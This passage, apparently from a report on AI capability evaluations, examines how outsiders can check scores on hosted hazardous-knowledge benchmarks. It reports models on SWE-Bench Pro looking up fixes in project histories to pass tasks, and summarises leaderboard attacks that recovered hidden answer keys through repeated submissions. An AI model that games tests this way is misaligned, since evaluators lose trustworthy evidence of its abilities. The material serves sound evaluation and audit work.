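The attackers submitted random answers or routers designed to extract information. Most competitors submit real attempts at the task, and their models tend to make similar mistakes, so each new score reveals less. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers also react mainly to clear improvements, which would limit overfitting as the Ladder does. Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection may weaken when developers follow several criteria, but they leave open how often that happens in ordinary work.

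Kaggle competitors also know that the final ranking depends on data they cannot probe, so they gain little by overfitting to the live scores. The host of a hazardous test may have only one set of items, in which case the score it returns is also the final result.

Many of the reassuring results come from large tests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* says machine-learning test sets usually have 10,000 items or more. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 items and 2.6 on 322. A submitter has much more random variation to exploit on the smaller test, so the good record of Kaggle and ImageNet is only partly reassuring for hazardous tests.

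The contest studies could also miss a single attacker, because one entry would barely affect a comparison of all the teams. Whitehill, for example, recovered a whole answer key in a contest with 848 entrants. With a hazardous test, one successful attacker could be enough to cause harm.

Submission limits are the strongest reason to expect fewer problems on a hazardous test. At Kaggle's limit of five submissions a day, Whitehill needed about 20 days. Under NIST's limit of about four a year, the same attack would take more than 24 years, and the LiveBench attack would take 512 years. A strict limit would stop these attacks if submitters could not evade it with extra accounts. It would not stop a developer from testing a few variants and publishing the best score, as on Chatbot Arena, or from learning one sensitive detail from a few scores.

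## What outsiders can replicate from hosted scores

When a host returns only a few total scores, its test items are hard to extract, but outsiders also have little they can use to check a developer's claims. An outsider who requests a rerun and gets the same score has repeated the test but hasn't replicated it. The score could still be wrong, and recent audits have found serious faults in tests that several companies relied on.

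### The claims in a capability report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should disclose when reporting a chemical or biological test. Its checklist, developed in consultation with 23 experts, covers the threat, the test items, the grading, the model's set-up, the scores, the comparison with humans and the conclusions. It assesses only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every point with a poor test.

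| Claim in the report | Can total scores from a host check it? | What else an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores what its developer said | Yes, if the host runs the same version with the same settings | A description of the settings |
| One model scores higher than another | Only if the gap is large | Marks for each item, or a comparison by the host |
| A different prompt or set of tools changes the result | Yes, if the host runs both | Transcripts, to learn why |
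| The model beats human experts | Only the model's side | The experts' answers and how the host recruited them |
| The items and the answer key are correct | No | The items, the key and someone who knows the subject |
| The test measures the hazard it names | No | The items and knowledge of how an attack would work |
| A low score reflects inability | No | The number of refusals and a run without safeguards |
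| The grading was sound | No | The model's outputs and the grading rules |

### Checking a developer's score

A host can check a developer's claimed score by running the test itself, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI's o3. In December 2024 OpenAI said the model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, the mathematics test it had commissioned from Epoch AI. Epoch AI tested the released model and found a score of about 10%, which it published on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

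Both figures may be accurate. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* explains that OpenAI probably got the higher one from a version with more computing power than the model it released. The smaller o3-mini also had two very different scores. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch AI wrote that Epoch's own run gave 11% and that Epoch did not know what OpenAI's higher figure meant. OpenAI might have used more computing power, other tools, or a majority vote over many attempts. A hosted score can therefore reveal a discrepancy that even the host cannot explain.

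Publishing the settings makes such discrepancies easier to investigate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the full prompt and the limits, and links to the code. A model can use up to 1,000,000 tokens, must submit an answer once it has used 660,000, and can run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each. Epoch AI has also released 12 problems and recommends that readers study the run records for public problems. The host of a hazardous test could publish the same kinds of settings, and records for a few harmless items, without revealing the other items.

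### Changing the set-up

A host can show how much tools matter by running a model twice with different tools. SWE-Bench Pro is a programming test with tasks from real software projects, and later versions of those projects often contain the solution. The software company Cursor tested Claude Opus 4.8 Max on it, then tested it again with the projects' change histories blocked and internet access restricted. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog.

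Anyone could see that drop by comparing the two total scores. Cursor had to examine the transcripts to find the cause, and it concluded that the model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Together, these results suggest that the model could have solved many of those tasks without looking up the fix, because blocking the sources removed only about a sixth of its successes.

### Telling two models apart

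Suppose model A gets 169 of 322 hazardous items right and model B gets 153. A leads by 16 items, or about 5 percentage points. An outsider who has only the totals must treat them as two separate samples. Near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 322) ≈ 0.039.

Dividing the lead by the standard error gives *z* ≈ 1.3. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five, so the totals do not show that A is better. Researchers usually want *z* to be at least 1.96, which equally good models would reach about one time in 20.

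The models answered the same items, however, and the host knows how their marks compare:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 133 | 36 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 133 |

Both models got the same mark on 266 items, which do not help to separate them. On the other 56, equally good models should each win about half. A won 36 and B won 20, so

*z* = (36 − 20) / √(36 + 20) ≈ 2.1.

Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time. The same totals could also come from a more even split. If A had won 88 items and B 72, A would still lead by 16, but *z* would be only 1.3.

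The host can settle this by releasing only the two counts, 36 and 20, without publishing any item's mark. The counts add at most about 7 bits of information to the totals, while a full list of marks could carry 322 bits for each model.

But the calculation assumes the answer key is right. If most of A's 36 wins came from items with wrong answers in the key, *z* would still be 2.1, and A would lead because of the host's mistakes.

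### What the item audits found

More than 60 mathematicians worked on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and other experts reviewed each problem. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that a second review of a random sample still found errors in about one problem in 20.

Later reviews found many more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. In June, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The early review covered a smaller version of the test and may have counted errors differently, but such a large gap suggests that it also missed many.

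Outsiders had been reading FrontierMath scores for about 18 months by then. They could not have found the errors from those scores, because a model is marked as failing both when the answer key is wrong and when the problem is too hard for it. Low scores were also unsurprising, since Epoch AI had designed the test to be extremely difficult. Among AI developers, only OpenAI had access to the withheld problems and solutions.

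Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore mattered little to readers who only wanted to know which model was best. They would matter more in a test with a danger threshold. If the answer key were wrong for 30% of the items, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 70%, and a developer with a threshold of 80% would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

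Removing faulty items can change rankings too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second on the school arithmetic test GSM8K after other researchers removed the test's faulty items.

OpenAI's audits of two programming tests show how much material reviewers need. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the grading program required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions, so many valid solutions failed. Three experts had checked every task before the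 test's release and missed such faults.

The 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among those OpenAI selected because they looked suspicious, so it does not apply to the whole test. At least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, were flawed.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures could be too low.

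An outside auditor who could read the tasks, quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of them unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. The auditor reported the problem to the test's owners but got no reply.

Broken tasks can make a score too high. OpenAI put frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks at 80.3%, but by its own lower estimate only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some grading programs accepted incomplete fixes, and a model that had seen a project's code in training might have guessed an unstated requirement.

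OpenAI found evidence of the second problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the instructions had left out, and this recall counted toward a score meant to measure programming skill.

### Finding suspicious items from their marks

Marks for each item can show reviewers where to look. Truong and colleagues start from the usual practice of summarising a model's ability in one total. If that is justified, a model with more ability should have a better chance on every item:

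P(model *i* gets item *j* right) = σ(*θᵢ* − *zⱼ*)

Here *θᵢ* is the model's ability, *zⱼ* is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference between them into the probability of a correct answer. Under this formula, models that get one item right should be more likely to get any other item right. A wrong answer key can reverse this pattern, because strong models give the true answer and are marked wrong, while some weak models give the wrong answer listed in the key and are marked right.

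For each of nine tests, Truong and colleagues calculated how well the marks on each item agreed with the marks on the other items, then gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious items. In the best case, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. On GSM8K, the method led an expert to 16 faulty items that an earlier manual review had missed.

The method needs many different models, because models with similar training make similar mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. SecureBio's dashboard covers nine companies, so even a well-established host of hazardous tests might struggle to meet this standard.

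With fewer models, a host can use a simpler rule. *BioEVAL* (2026) tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions about bioengineering. It then had experts review 40 of the questions again: 20 that every model had answered correctly and the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly. The experts did not have to read the other 340 questions, but they would have missed any faults in them.

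*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes its flags for suspicious patterns as a guide for reviewers that does not confirm defects. Results on sound items can conflict if the items test different skills. On a hazardous biology test, for example, models that are good at fixing laboratory procedures may be poor at recalling facts about pathogens. An outsider with the marks could tell the host which items to examine, but someone would still have to read those items to confirm a fault.

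### Whether the score supports the conclusion

Even a test with a perfect answer key may measure the wrong thing. Ho and Berg compared three public biology tests that AI companies often use. They considered SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test the most informative because its questions cover practical problems that someone working with viruses would face. They thought WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, seemed more like a science quiz.

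The third, LAB-Bench, includes a section called ProtocolQA, in which researchers put artificial errors into published laboratory instructions and ask the model to find them. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct instructions. They could make this criticism because the test's makers had published its method. Knowing only that a model had scored 80% on a "laboratory safety" test would not have been enough.

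Truong and colleagues give another example. The safety test AIR-Bench included a request for a harmful stereotype about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". In British slang, "bird" can mean a woman. Models that missed this meaning wrote harmless stories about birds and got better safety scores than models that understood the request.

A low score is hard to interpret for a different reason. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to bring it out, or safeguards may have blocked the answers. Suppose a model gets 129 of 322 items right, or 40%. It might have answered the other 193 wrongly, or it might have refused 150 and answered 43 wrongly, and so got 75% of the items it attempted right. A host can distinguish these cases by publishing the number of refusals, which reveals very little about any item. But the host still needs to run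 the model without safeguards to find out how it would have answered the items it refused.

Grading errors are harder to find, because a reviewer has to read the model's outputs as well as the questions and answer key. Truong and colleagues had an AI model check the first 100 GSM8K items, and people then checked its judgments. About 30 items had problems, and grading was at fault in roughly 28 of them. On one item, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

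AI graders can make subtler errors. In a small trial, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that AI judges changed some of their scores when they were no longer judging blind. A host could reduce this bias by hiding which model wrote each answer, but an outsider could not tell from the total scores whether the host had done this.

### Partial remedies and what they reveal

A host could release each model's score on each item without publishing the test, identifying items only by arbitrary numbers. Outsiders would see, for instance, that model A got item 0417 right and model B got it wrong, but they would not see the question. They could then compare models and look for suspicious patterns.

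A list of results by item number is fairly safe to publish after a model handover. Under host querying, a developer might have recorded the questions. If the host used the same item numbers in every run, the developer could vary its answers to try to match numbers to questions, and then see which of its answers were right. Renumbering the items for each publication would make this harder, but readers could no longer track an item across publications.

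With transcripts and the answer key, a vetted reader could resolve more of the open questions by checking for refusals, grading errors and signs that a model had memorized an item. But the reader would see the questions and the model's correct answers, so the host would need the same protections as an owner that shares its virology test with approved researchers.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in their reports. Several developers already share many details with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. The public would then have to trust one more organisation, but one that had read the evidence. The statement would be more useful than a general endorsement if it named the checks, for example "we read 50 refused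 answers and agreed with 47 of the grades".

A host can also prove that it has not changed its test by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each item. To make one, the host combines the item with a secret random number and scrambles the result. Rajore and colleagues compare the commitment to a locked box, because nobody can see the item inside and the host cannot replace it. If the host later discloses the item and its random number, anyone can check that they match the commitment. The random number also stops attackers from testing guesses, which they could do if the host published plain hashes of the answers.

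The host still has to prove that it used the committed items in the run. An enclave can check this by itself. Without one, the host needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a proof that a score came from a particular hidden model and a declared, public test set. A hazardous test would need a version that hides the test set too.

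Commitments do not show that the test items are good. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) calls scores on a private test "information-free in a vacuum". A host could commit to 322 wrong answers and then give a valid proof that a model scored 0%. The method is more useful for comparisons, because readers can confirm that two models, or this year's model and last year's, were tested on the same items.

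TRUCE, by Rajore and colleagues, combines commitments with a random audit of the test items. The host first commits to every item. An auditor then chooses some at random, and the host opens the commitments for those items. The auditor chooses the sample because the host could pick its best items.

Suppose the auditor examines 100 items and finds all of them sound. If fewer than 95% of the items in the whole set were sound, the chance of this result would be at most

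0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that at least 95% are sound. But the auditor has now read 100 items with their answers, which is almost a third of a 322-item test.

A host could have an auditor check for widespread faults while exposing only ten items. If 42% of the items were faulty, as in FrontierMath, the chance that ten random items would all be sound would be 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%.

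These figures assume that the auditor notices every fault, which the reviewers of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified did not. If the auditor caught only half the faults, a test with 5% faulty items would pass the 100-item audit about 8% of the time instead of 0.6%. Few large tests are free of errors, so a host would tell readers more by reporting how many sampled items failed and why than by reporting only a pass or fail.

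Rajore and colleagues mention that a host could also cheat by showing the auditor a good test and using a poor one for the scores. To prevent this, the host must give the auditor and the model's developer the same commitments, and the enclave must check them before the run.

An audit can also run inside the enclave, so that only its result comes out. This works for any check a program can perform, such as looking for duplicate items. An AI model might check the answers too. In the GSM8K trial, 98% of the items the AI reviewer flagged as faulty were faulty, but those were school arithmetic problems that leading models could already solve. An AI reviewer would be less reliable on expert virology questions that it could not answer itself.

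### A second, independently written test

These remedies all involve examining the original test, so none of them replicates a result. If two groups write separate tests of the same hazard and both find that a model has a dangerous skill, a faulty answer key is a much less likely explanation. The second group needs only a clear description of the skill and does not have to see the first group's items.

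The two tests have to differ in ways that keep them from sharing the same faults. SWE-Bench Pro came after SWE-bench Verified and had new tasks, but these also came from the histories of software projects. OpenAI found similar faults in both, including grading programs that required details the tasks didn't state. It now recommends tests that experts write from scratch. This helps to keep items out of training data but doesn't ensure that they are correct, since experts also wrote FrontierMath from scratch and it still had errors. For hazardous biology, the second group should ideally have different experts, suppliers and graders, though there may be few qualified people to choose from.

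A second test exposes answer-key errors best when the model is strong. Suppose a model knows 90% of the answers, and every faulty item marks the correct answer wrong. The model would score about 52% on a test with 42% faulty items and about 86% on one with 5%, and the gap would prompt an investigation. A model that knew only 10% of the answers would score about 6% and 9.5%, which looks like ordinary variation. Answer-key errors can therefore go unnoticed while models are weak and start to matter as models approach a danger threshold.

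Readers cannot compare the two percentages directly, because one test may be harder. Both hosts should run several of the same reference models and, if possible, recruit similar human experts. The hosts can then check whether the new model ranks the same against these models and experts on both tests. Even if the tests are equally hard, a model's scores near 50% on two sets of 322 items will often differ by up to about 8 points by chance.

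The evidence includes few such pairs, partly because, as Ho and Berg found, companies rarely run their models on each other's tests. The two prompt sets in the Gemini pilot by Trask and colleagues had different purposes, so results from one could not confirm results from the other.

A second hazardous test also creates a second answer key that someone could steal. Writing fewer items can limit this risk. With 100 new items and the original 322, scores near 50% would have to differ by more than about 11 points to rule out chance. The comparison would be too coarse to rank similar models, but it could reveal an answer key as faulty as FrontierMath's once models were good enough to be dangerous.
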